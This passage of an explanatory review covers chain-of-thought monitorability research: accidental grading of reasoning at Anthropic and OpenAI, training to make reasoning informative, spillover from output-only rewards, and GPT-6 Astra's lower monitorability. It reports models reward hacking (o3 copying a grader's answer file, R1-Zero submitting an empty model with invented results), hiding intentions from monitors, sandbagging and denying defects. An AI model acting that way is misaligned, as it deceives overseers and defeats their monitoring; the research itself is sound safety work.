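Models also had much more trouble learning to satisfy conflicting rewards. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no loss of monitorability even though the reward created an incentive to hide something.

The predictions held, but only two small tasks were tested, and the researchers knew what computation each one needed. A developer training a model on many kinds of task would have to work that out for each kind, and a learned grader's preferences are harder to state than a rule about capitals. The scheme also mainly concerns computation that the model has to do in writing. It offers less guidance about remarks that the model could drop without doing worse on the task, such as an admission that it followed a hint.

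### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model for stating bad intentions can remove the statements without removing the behaviour. This is the usual argument for keeping the chain of thought out of the reward. Without those statements, the behaviour is harder to detect, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

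The advice is easy to break by accident. Many tasks have no simple checker, so a language model reads a transcript of the attempt and scores it. If the transcript includes the reasoning, the reasoning can affect the score even if nobody intended it to.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A commenter on Redwood's post quotes a passage that limits the error to computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, near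 the end of its training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. If only 0.01% contain reasoning, the chance is about 1%. For rarer errors, Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score changes.

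The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. After building a system to detect such training automatically, it checked past runs and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the rollouts.

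OpenAI looked for damage in several ways, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- It tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also reran the training and found no effect on the score. It did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
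- It ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to grading than the training of any affected model had, and the properties that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

Redwood Research, which saw a draft and persuaded OpenAI to add missing details, mostly agrees that serious damage is unlikely. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, and Redwood's reviewer writes that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused.

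A small effect is harder to exclude. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. The whole run may have involved ten trillion tokens, according to a guess in the review. At that size, 1% of 1.5% of the run is 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more training than in almost any published experiment on the subject.

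The review describes one way such a small effect could matter. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalizes it only in those rollouts. That is 15 in every million rollouts overall. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. Over a long training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

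Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt at a harmful action. Developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its output could also learn not to reveal such goals in their reasoning. The review adds that some of OpenAI's claims rest on data it did not share, so its post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting the evidence.

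### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A growing group of researchers think that developers should train reasoning to be informative instead of only protecting it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from the conditional mutual information $I(O; C \mid X)$. This is the amount by which reading the chain $C$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$, beyond what the prompt $X$ already reveals. Let $Y$ be the property of the output that a monitor wants to know, such as whether a program cheats. Then

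$$I(O; C \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + I(O; C \mid X, Y)$$

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;C\mid X)}$. If the chain carries no information about the output, both terms are zero and the monitor gains nothing. But a chain can carry information about the output and still be useless to the monitor, for instance if it determines the variable names in a program but contains no evidence of whether the program cheats.

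GRPO already samples several rollouts for each question, so the estimate is cheap. For rollout $i$ in a group of $n$, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, c_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, c_k)\right]$$

The reward compares the probability of a rollout's output after its own chain with the average probability of that output after all the chains in the group. Suppose there are two rollouts with one-token answers. If the first chain leads to answer A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5, so a first rollout that answers A gets a reward of $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$. If both chains lead to A with probability 0.9, it gets zero, however clear its derivation. The reward is therefore most informative where the outputs vary.

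In this first paper, the researchers added the mutual-information term to rewards for tasks with deliberate loopholes, such as mathematics questions on which the checker accepted any negative number. When the reward included a monitor's verdict on the reasoning but not this term, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models learned to cheat while the monitor became less accurate. With the term added, the monitor stayed accurate. Cheating never became established in mathematics, disappeared from a coding task during training, and became less common in a task on formal theorem statements.

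Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October, turn the idea into a separate stage after ordinary training, with no task reward, labels or monitor. Two changes make it more cautious. Within each group, rewards above the 75th percentile count as equal, so training concentrates on the less informative chains. The second change limits how far the outputs that follow a given chain may drift from those of the starting model:

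$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, c)}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x, c)}\right)^2\right] - 1 \le \epsilon$$

If a model was equally likely to produce either of two outputs and becomes certain to produce one of them, that is a change of exactly 1 on this scale. The limit matters because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code would score as well as plain English. If "par?" used to lead to a parity check, giving it a new meaning counts toward the limit $\epsilon$.

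They applied this stage to models whose reasoning they had first made less informative. One was a coding model trained against a monitor. Another was a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and conceal its reasons.

| Measure | Before | After, with $\epsilon = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: responses that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating responses that the monitor flags | 1.4% | 37.4% |
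| Coding: other responses wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Coding: correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Support: responses that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: denials that the monitor flags | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The coding monitor still misses most of the remaining cheating, but undetected cheating falls from 85% of all responses to about 17%. Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheating responses but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others, and only 20.7% of solutions were correct.

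A third model, gpt-oss-120b, had learned to shorten its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the new stage recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. The recovery was small in absolute terms, because the whole loss was only 0.31 points on a 0-to-4 scale, on which a judge model rates how complete and readable the reasoning is. In the appendix, the recovered model also scores 3.465, lower than the shortened model's 3.480 in the main text, so the two sets of scores cannot be directly comparable.

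Ratings of completeness can also mislead. In the first paper's mathematics task, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward raised the reasoning's completeness rating from 2.13 to 3.27, while the monitor's accuracy fell.

The gains were smaller on undamaged models. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe responses rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one safety test and by 3 to 5 points on two others. In gpt-oss-120b, the share of chains with at least one passage that measurably changed the answer went from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, within the margin of error, while the chains grew from 71 to 115 sentences. So the training made answers more predictable from the reasoning but did much less to make them depend on it.

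A model might also exploit the reward by repeating its answer in the reasoning. In the first paper, Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The answer appeared at least twice in 55% of reasoning chains, compared with 4% under a standard prompt, and the estimate of mutual information rose by about a quarter. A judge found deliberate attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of responses, from which the researchers conclude that current models do not meaningfully game it. But a model can learn to repeat its answer without writing that it intends to exploit the reward.

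### Rewarding models for naming what influenced them

Mutual information covers everything about the output. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, train for something narrower, the open mention of an influence. They built pairs of prompts that differ in one added element: a relevant fact, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, or an incentive to deceive. For each pair, they specified a target behaviour that the addition would encourage. One of their three training methods is GRPO with this reward:

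| | Reasoning cites the added element and commits to the target | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Output shows the target behaviour** | +4 | −2 |
| **Output does not** | −2 | 0 |

A language model makes the two judgments in separate calls, seeing only the output in one and only the reasoning in the other. The other two methods give a copy of the model extra instructions to explain the influence, and train the original to imitate the copy's reasoning or its word-by-word predictions.

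Measuring the result takes care because the target behaviour may occur without the added element. Suppose it occurs in 80 of 100 responses with the addition and 20 of 100 without, and the monitor flags 48 of the 80. At least 60 of the 80 are due to the addition. If exactly 60 are, the detection rate for those 60 could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. It is 80% if all 48 flags fall among them, and 47% if 20 flags fall on the other 20 responses, leaving 28 for the 60. Fu and colleagues show that an earlier measure from OpenAI gives only the upper figure, and they report both. They multiply each figure by the share of responses without the target behaviour that the monitor does not flag.

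The researchers tested every combination of three models, three training methods and three monitors, 27 in all. The upper score rose in all 27 and the lower one in 26, but the gains varied widely. With gpt-oss-120b as the monitor, reinforcement learning raised Mistral Small's upper score from 45.8 to 76.3 and its lower score from 36.6 to 61.6. With the same method and monitor, Qwen3.5-9B's scores rose by only 0.75 and 0.07. None of the three monitors had served as the judge in training, so the models did not simply learn to satisfy that judge. The researchers did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons.

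The reward is higher for openly doing what the added element encourages than for ignoring it, so training can make responses that ignore it less likely. Suppose that a prompt gives a reason to deceive. Of eight responses, two deceive openly and get 4 each, two deceive without giving the reason and get −2 each, and four are honest, don't mention the pressure and get 0. The mean is 0.5, so the honest responses are below it and GRPO makes them less likely. The scores measure how well a monitor detects the behaviour, not how often it occurs, so this change would not appear in them.

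### Whether to score reasoning at all

Both proposals differ from the penalty that OpenAI warned about because they reward a relation between the reasoning and the output. In the programming example, a bonus of 0.5 for reasoning that reveals the plan would raise the reward for the described shortcut to 1.4 and leave the undescribed one at 0.8. The model would earn less by concealing the shortcut, but cheating openly would still earn more than an honest attempt, which would get only 0.8.

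The main objection is that reasoning trained to look informative may be less useful as evidence afterwards. Redwood Research warns that if developers train on a property they meant to keep for testing, the test can badly mislead them. A model trained to explain influences on command might explain the kinds it has practised and omit others. Anwar and colleagues checked for a related risk, that the training would make models better at changing their reasoning on instruction. After adjustment for length, the shortened gpt-oss-120b complied with 6.1% of such instructions before the new stage and 6.0% or 7.0% after it, depending on $\epsilon$. This is reassuring about deliberate control, but it does not show which influences a model would leave out.

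Leaving the reasoning unscored is not enough to keep it informative. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that fine-tuning on earlier models' output, or spillover from rewards on the output alone, does more damage than the small amount of accidental scoring of the reasoning, and warns against focusing too much on accidental scoring.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a way to make reasoning more informative without scoring it. They collect responses that earned different rewards during training and have a language model propose descriptions of what the reward favours. They keep the description that most helps an untrained model score well and add it to the training prompts. The model being trained then tends to write about the actual reward. For example, it wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" on a task that rewarded programs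 for failing some tests. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method does not stop the cheating, and it depends on the language model identifying the flaw in the reward. The flaws in these experiments were simple, such as a preference for answers that exceed a word limit.

The disagreement is narrower in practice than it first appears, because Anwar and colleagues present their training as an addition to shielding reasoning from direct pressure. They have also tested it only on controlled examples, not on failures that arose naturally in stronger models. Keeping task graders and penalties for misbehaviour away from the reasoning is therefore still the safer default. A developer who adds a stage to make reasoning more informative should test it with monitors and kinds of misbehaviour not used in the training, and check whether the misbehaviour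 itself has become more common.

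## How scoring only the output can still distort the reasoning

Training can distort a model's reasoning even when graders see only the final output. If a developer penalises something in the output, it can also appear less often in the chain of thought. Researchers call this spillover.

### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

When the reward $R$ depends only on the output $o$, the policy gradient has one part for the tokens of the chain of thought $c$ and one for the tokens of the output:

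$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

The same chain can lead to different outputs, so its average effect in the first part depends on the expected reward of the outputs that follow it:

$$V(c) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\,[R(o)]$$

On average, the first part changes the reasoning exactly as a CoT reward of $V(c)$ would. This effect improves ungraded reasoning when correct answers are rewarded. It also makes reasoning rarer if it tends to lead to penalised outputs, even when the reasoning is accurate.

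The second part changes the probabilities of output tokens by adjusting weights that also produce the reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a language model generates both kinds of token in the same way. A habit the model learns in its outputs can therefore carry over into its reasoning.

### A word that fades from both

Suppose a developer wants answers that sound confident and subtracts 1 from the score whenever the final output contains the word "guess". In a group of 16 responses, eight use the word in their reasoning, for example in "this is only a guess". The word also appears in the outputs of five of those eight and one of the other eight.

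Six of the 16 responses lose a point, so the mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each penalised response has an advantage of −1.29, and each of the others has +0.77. The reasoning contains "guess" in five of the penalised responses and three of the others, and the advantages of these eight add up to $5 \times (-1.29) + 3 \times 0.77 \approx -4.1$. Training therefore makes the word rarer in the reasoning, where it would have shown a reader that the model was unsure.

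This pressure stops if the model learns to leave the word out of its output regardless of its reasoning, because $V(c)$ is then the same whether or not the reasoning contains the word. The result depends on whether the model learns this before the word becomes rare in its reasoning, because the reward would not bring it back.

The shared weights can have a similar effect even if the developer leaves the reasoning tokens out of the update. Suppose, as a simplification, that the log-odds of writing "guess" are the sum of a general tendency and a separate adjustment for reasoning or for output. If training lowers the log-odds in outputs by 2, and half of that drop comes from the general tendency, the log-odds in reasoning fall by 1. If the word started in 35% of outputs and 50% of reasoning chains, it would then appear in 7% of outputs and 27% of reasoning chains. The effect would be smaller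 in a model that handles the two kinds of text more separately.

### Separating the reasoning from the output

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) described both routes in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. OpenAI had proposed keeping reasoning monitorable by training only against monitors that see the output but not the reasoning. Drori and colleagues showed that this training can still produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour.

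They proposed a remedy for each route. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, so that a habit learned in outputs cannot spread through shared weights. The other applies the output penalty only to output tokens, while the task reward still reaches the reasoning. The remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Neither remedy blocks both routes by itself. A separate reasoning model still learns to avoid chains with a low $V(c)$ if the penalty reaches it, and a penalty on output tokens alone still changes any weights used for both the reasoning and the output.

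The hint experiments by Jia and colleagues offer some indirect support for spillover. They let only the reasoning tokens update the weights, which removes the second part of the gradient, and their model kept mentioning hints. But this change also stopped the model from learning to go straight from the question to the answer, which could explain the result without spillover.

### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

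In the example with "guess", the reward measured what the developer wanted, but often it does not. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) distinguishes the reward for the intended task, $R$, from the proxy used in training, $\hat{R}$. An error in the proxy does harm only if it changes which responses score higher. For example, if a checker adds five points to every response, the error disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

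A misspecified reward has errors that favour unwanted responses, and reward hacking exploits those errors. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example in which the task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another, and a program runs a few tests on the function. The submitted function instead ends the whole program with the exit code for success, so no test runs and the checker records a pass.

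Training reinforces this trick as strongly as it would a real solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the same problem in tasks built from public software projects, where an agent has to fix a reported bug and hidden tests check the repair. Agents can delete tests, write special cases for the test inputs, or search the project's files for the fix that its developers eventually made.

### Three flawed rewards

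Yan and Hewitt studied how scoring only the output affects a model's reasoning. They trained two versions of each model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed one.

| Task | Instruction | Correct reward favours | Flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Answers within the limit | Answers over the limit |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Equal scores | 0.9 for Google's Gemini, 0.1 for Anthropic's Claude |
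| Coding | Pass all the tests | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all |

The word limit was long enough to fit about 90% of a model's ordinary answers. In the judging task, the prompt named the model family behind each of two responses that human raters had liked equally. The researchers used two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the question, the stated aim and the chain of thought, and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim.

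By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked in 87% of responses on average, and the models with correct rewards produced such outputs in 5%. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacking responses.

On the length task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the answers could be three times too long. On the judging task, the models' preference for Gemini rarely appeared in their reasoning. On the coding task, the result varied between runs of the same model. In some runs, the gpt-oss models drafted the faulty program in their reasoning, where the monitor could check it. In others, the reasoning shrank to a phrase such as "Output code".

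In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the monitorability scores were low throughout training, although the title suggests a decline. The models learned a new behaviour without learning to write about it. The fading of "guess" was different because the reasoning lost something that it used to contain.

Yan and Hewitt attribute the gap to the models' tendency to reason about what is in the prompt while learning to do whatever earns the reward. This is consistent with how GRPO computes its updates, which do not favor or discourage remarks that are equally common in long and short answers and cannot reinforce a remark that the model never writes.

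The distortion does not require an open contradiction between the instruction and the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt and trained again, the average scores fell slightly. The larger gpt-oss model was an exception. Its reasoning listed many topics to cover, which the monitor classified as a sign of a long answer.

Such lists did affect the output. When Yan and Hewitt gave the untrained models the reasoning from the length task, those models exceeded the limit in 85 to 93% of responses. The reasoning affected the responses even where it never mentioned length, and the monitor still missed most of the hacking.

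### Reward Description Training

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, Reward Description Training, uses two training runs, the first of which produces a description of the reward. Every ten steps, the researchers sample responses to 50 separate questions and store the rewards. A language model reads some of the responses to the five questions whose rewards varied most and proposes eight descriptions, of which the researchers keep one.

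The second run starts again from the original model. The model writes half of the responses in each group with the description in the prompt and half without it. When every prompt included the description, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the reward, so mentioning it gave no response an advantage over the rest of its group. The update treats every response as if it had been written without the description, as Zelikman and colleagues did with answer hints in STaR.

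The table shows averages over the three models. One score measures how well the monitor recognises responses that hack, and the other measures how well it recognises any response from a model with a flawed reward. Both scores have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of these cases that the monitor catches with the share of other cases that it does not flag.

| Task | Training | Hacking responses | Score for hacking | Score for flawed reward |
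|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ordinary | 100% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Length | With description | 78% | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Judging | Ordinary | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Judging | With description | 100% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Coding | Ordinary | 62% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Coding | With description | 60% | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The monitor now caught 85% of hacking responses. The small gain in the first coding score is partly due to the definition of hacking. A model may write that it needs a faulty program and then produce one that fails every test. That program earns no reward, so it does not count as hacking, and flagging it counts against the monitor.

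Most of the drop in hacking on the length task comes from the larger gpt-oss model, which hacked in only 45% of responses after the new training. The monitor also raised false alarms. In the judging task, the correct reward was described as favouring a tie regardless of quality. The monitor flagged models that learned to write this as suspicious, although they were doing what the researchers intended.

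A developer with an accurate description of the flaw could also correct the reward before the second run, so for flaws that are easy to fix, the description may be more useful than the training that follows it.

### The same problems with and without a loophole

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, compared correct and flawed scores more directly. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and programming, with and without a loophole. In one mathematics loophole, the right answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number.

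The models learned to use both loopholes while their reasoning still looked like ordinary mathematics. In one problem, a horse collects carrots on a chessboard and pays some of them as rent, and the number before the question is 0. The model calculates that the horse earns 128 carrots and pays 126, which leaves 2, but then concludes that the answer is 0 because the rent always exceeds the earnings. With the other loophole, a model calculates 22 and answers −22.

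To see how much of the reasoning a model needed, Wang and colleagues cut it off at various points, made the model answer immediately and recorded the average reward. Models trained with the disguised answer could earn the reward even when cut off near the start of their reasoning, while models trained without a loophole usually needed most of it. When the researchers used GRPO with a sound checker, the reward for early answers fell during training, which suggests that the model came to rely more on its written reasoning.

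This test detected hacking better than a monitor that read the text. The two were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks that are caught and has a maximum of 1. With the disguised answer in mathematics, the test scored close to 1 and the monitor about 0.7. In programming, where the prompt contained a full solution and an instruction to disclose any use of it, the test scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. However, an honest model that keeps rechecking a right answer can also look like it is hacking.

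A correct score does not guarantee informative reasoning either. Xiong and colleagues usually saw early gains in monitorability, but training Qwen3-4B on science questions alone clearly lowered its monitorability on code and on a test for deliberate underperformance. Raising the length limit in mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens reduced the smaller model's average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. These scores come mostly from tests that plant hints in prompts, so they are not comparable with Yan and Hewitt's.

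### When models write the shortcut down

Models often describe their shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that required several steps with software tools and offered opportunities to cheat. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit rationale.

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log took about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two. In another task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a small prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions, noticed that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results. In its reasoning, R1-Zero justified this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

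The models usually presented such steps as efficient, so a monitor has to recognise cheating that the model doesn't admit to. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes more explicit reasoning, in which models acknowledge the rules of a game and dismiss the legitimate options before breaking the rules.

R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of Thaman's tests and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. The two share a base model but differ in all their later training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Thaman also tested finished models without training them on these tasks.

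That may explain much of the contrast with Yan and Hewitt's results. Thaman's models had to discover each shortcut during the task, by finding a file or working out what a checker would accept, and writing down the steps helps with that. A model that has already learned to favour Gemini only has to put 0.9 next to the right name.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the plain answer in the prompt with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 in place of 12, and made some calculations longer than others. The models took longer to learn the harder versions but eventually earned nearly the full reward with all of them. A large monitor could detect the use of hints that needed more calculation, because the models had to write the calculation out. It was poor at detecting the use of plain answers and of the loophole for negative numbers. The hints that Chen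 and colleagues rewarded models for following were also easy to use, which may be why the models seldom mentioned them.

The content of the prompt matters too. Thaman's models read about the shortcut in files that became part of their input, and Yan and Hewitt's models began to write about the reward once their training prompts described it. In ordinary training with a flawed reward, the input doesn't describe the flaw, and the model can learn to exploit it through many small updates.

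A model that mentions a shortcut in its reasoning may also stop doing so as training continues. If a developer penalises outputs that reveal the shortcut, both routes of spillover can remove mentions of it from the reasoning. Even without a penalty, a model might write out a shortcut while it is new and stop once training has made it routine, as may have happened with the ReasoningGym puzzles that models learned to solve without their written working. In that case, a monitor would be most likely to notice the shortcut early in training.

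## How much can be read from the reasoning of the largest models

Most controlled training experiments on chains of thought have used small open models. Evidence about the largest models comes mainly from their developers, above all OpenAI. Outsiders can check little of it because users see only summaries of the reasoning. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not made them harder to monitor. By September 2026, it was reporting a decline in monitorability.

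### Three kinds of test and one score

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of a model's behaviour from the information it is given. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in that fact can still follow it.

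OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

- An intervention test changes the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and asks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- A process test uses problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to work out which one the model took.
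- An outcome-property test uses something that researchers can measure in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², has the same form as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. It is the true-positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) times the true-negative rate (the share of other cases that it does not flag). A monitor that flags a share $f$ of all responses at random scores $f(1-f)$, which is at most 0.25, the score of a coin toss.

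In intervention tests, some responses would have shown the behaviour without the intervention. OpenAI corrects for this with the more generous of the two figures Fu and colleagues report.

Monitors did better in almost every setting when they had access to the reasoning, and models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But models were very hard to monitor on Scruples, a test for reasoning about pleasing the user.

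OpenAI also asked the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had made real use of a hint. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. Reading the model's reasoning about the follow-up question helped more than reading only its reply, so the reasoning apparently contained relevant information that the reply left out.

### Two training runs and a false alarm

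OpenAI then tracked the scores through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and stayed roughly level afterwards, much as it had in some of the small-scale experiments. OpenAI notes that these are only two data points and does not rule out a decline in much larger runs.

On one test, the score appeared to fall late in a run, but Guan and colleagues later found that the fall was a statistical artefact. The test gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, and measures whether a monitor can detect this in the reasoning. The fall had looked like a sign that the model was learning to hide its intentions.

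For each question, the researchers sampled 30 responses with the reason to underperform and 30 without it, and kept every question on which wrong answers were more frequent with the reason. If the true rate of wrong answers is 20% in both conditions, the difference between the two samples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points and is positive about half the time. About half of such questions therefore stay in the test, even though they contain no effect for the monitor to detect. As training went on, the model responded less and less to the reason, so these questions made up more of the test and lowered the monitor's score.

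The corrected method uses 18 responses from each condition to decide whether a question counts, and requires the difference between the conditions to be at least 1.96 times its standard error. It then computes the score from the other 12, because using the same responses for both steps would favour questions that had passed by luck. After about step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions passed, and Guan and colleagues no longer report a score for those steps.

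Models with more pretraining tended to be harder to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation needed to use the small model a monitorability tax. Larger models are probably harder to monitor because they do more computation for each token, so they need to write out less of their work. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

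### Control over the chain of thought

CoT controllability is a model's ability to change its own chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor. Researchers can't easily recreate the situations in which a model would do this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) instead measures how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning. Its test suite, CoT-Control, pairs more than 13,000 ordinary benchmark problems with instructions such as writing only in lower case, avoiding a certain word, or adding a given word to every sentence.

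Models mostly failed to follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a case in which GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning. It used the word, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and used it four more times. According to The Decoder, the same models followed such instructions in 38 to 69% of cases when the instructions applied to the final output.

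Accounts of the highest score differ. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models, while The Decoder gives 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's range may leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because that model was old by then.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. The control score of a version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell more than tenfold as it was trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

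Controllability is only a proxy for monitorability. Writing reasoning in lower case hides nothing, and a model that can do it may have no tendency to hide anything. A model with no control over its reasoning can still leave out what matters, as models do when they follow a hint without mentioning it. OpenAI warns that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability, and says it does not know why the scores were so low.

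### Solving problems without writing

No-CoT capability is how well a model solves tasks when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning first. If a model can solve a task this way, its chain of thought may contain no trace of how it solved the task. Researchers often express this capability as a time horizon, based on how long people need for the hardest problems the model can solve this way.

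This is also a proxy. Models often write out reasoning that they do not need, as R1 did when it repeatedly checked a two-line problem. They can also use reasoning that they do not write out. OpenAI suggests that concealed misbehaviour may be limited to tasks that a model can do without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on LessWrong, objects that a model can write down the harmless parts of a plan and leave out the incriminating ones. OpenAI's limit applies only if the harmful part of a task needs reasoning that would look harmful when written out.

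### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, has more control over its chain of thought, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. The system card, the technical report that accompanied the release, gives figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which *Astra is hard to monitor* and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* both report:

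| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Because the comparison holds length roughly constant, Astra's shorter reasoning can't explain the difference. One way to picture the size of the change is to suppose that a model slips at random, with the same small probability at every token. To get these results on chains of 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 would have to slip about once every 250 tokens, Sol once every 550 and Astra once every 2,000. (Real models sometimes ignore an instruction from the start, so the picture is a simplification.)

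Monitorability also fell in tests that gave Astra no incentive to hide anything, mainly because Astra writes less. When it wrote enough reasoning, a monitor could still learn a good deal from it, and on some tests the scores stayed almost perfect or close to Sol's. The drop was mostly in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, which *Astra is hard to monitor* describes as areas where a model's reasoning could be held against it. But these tasks may also need little written reasoning, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from the scores alone.

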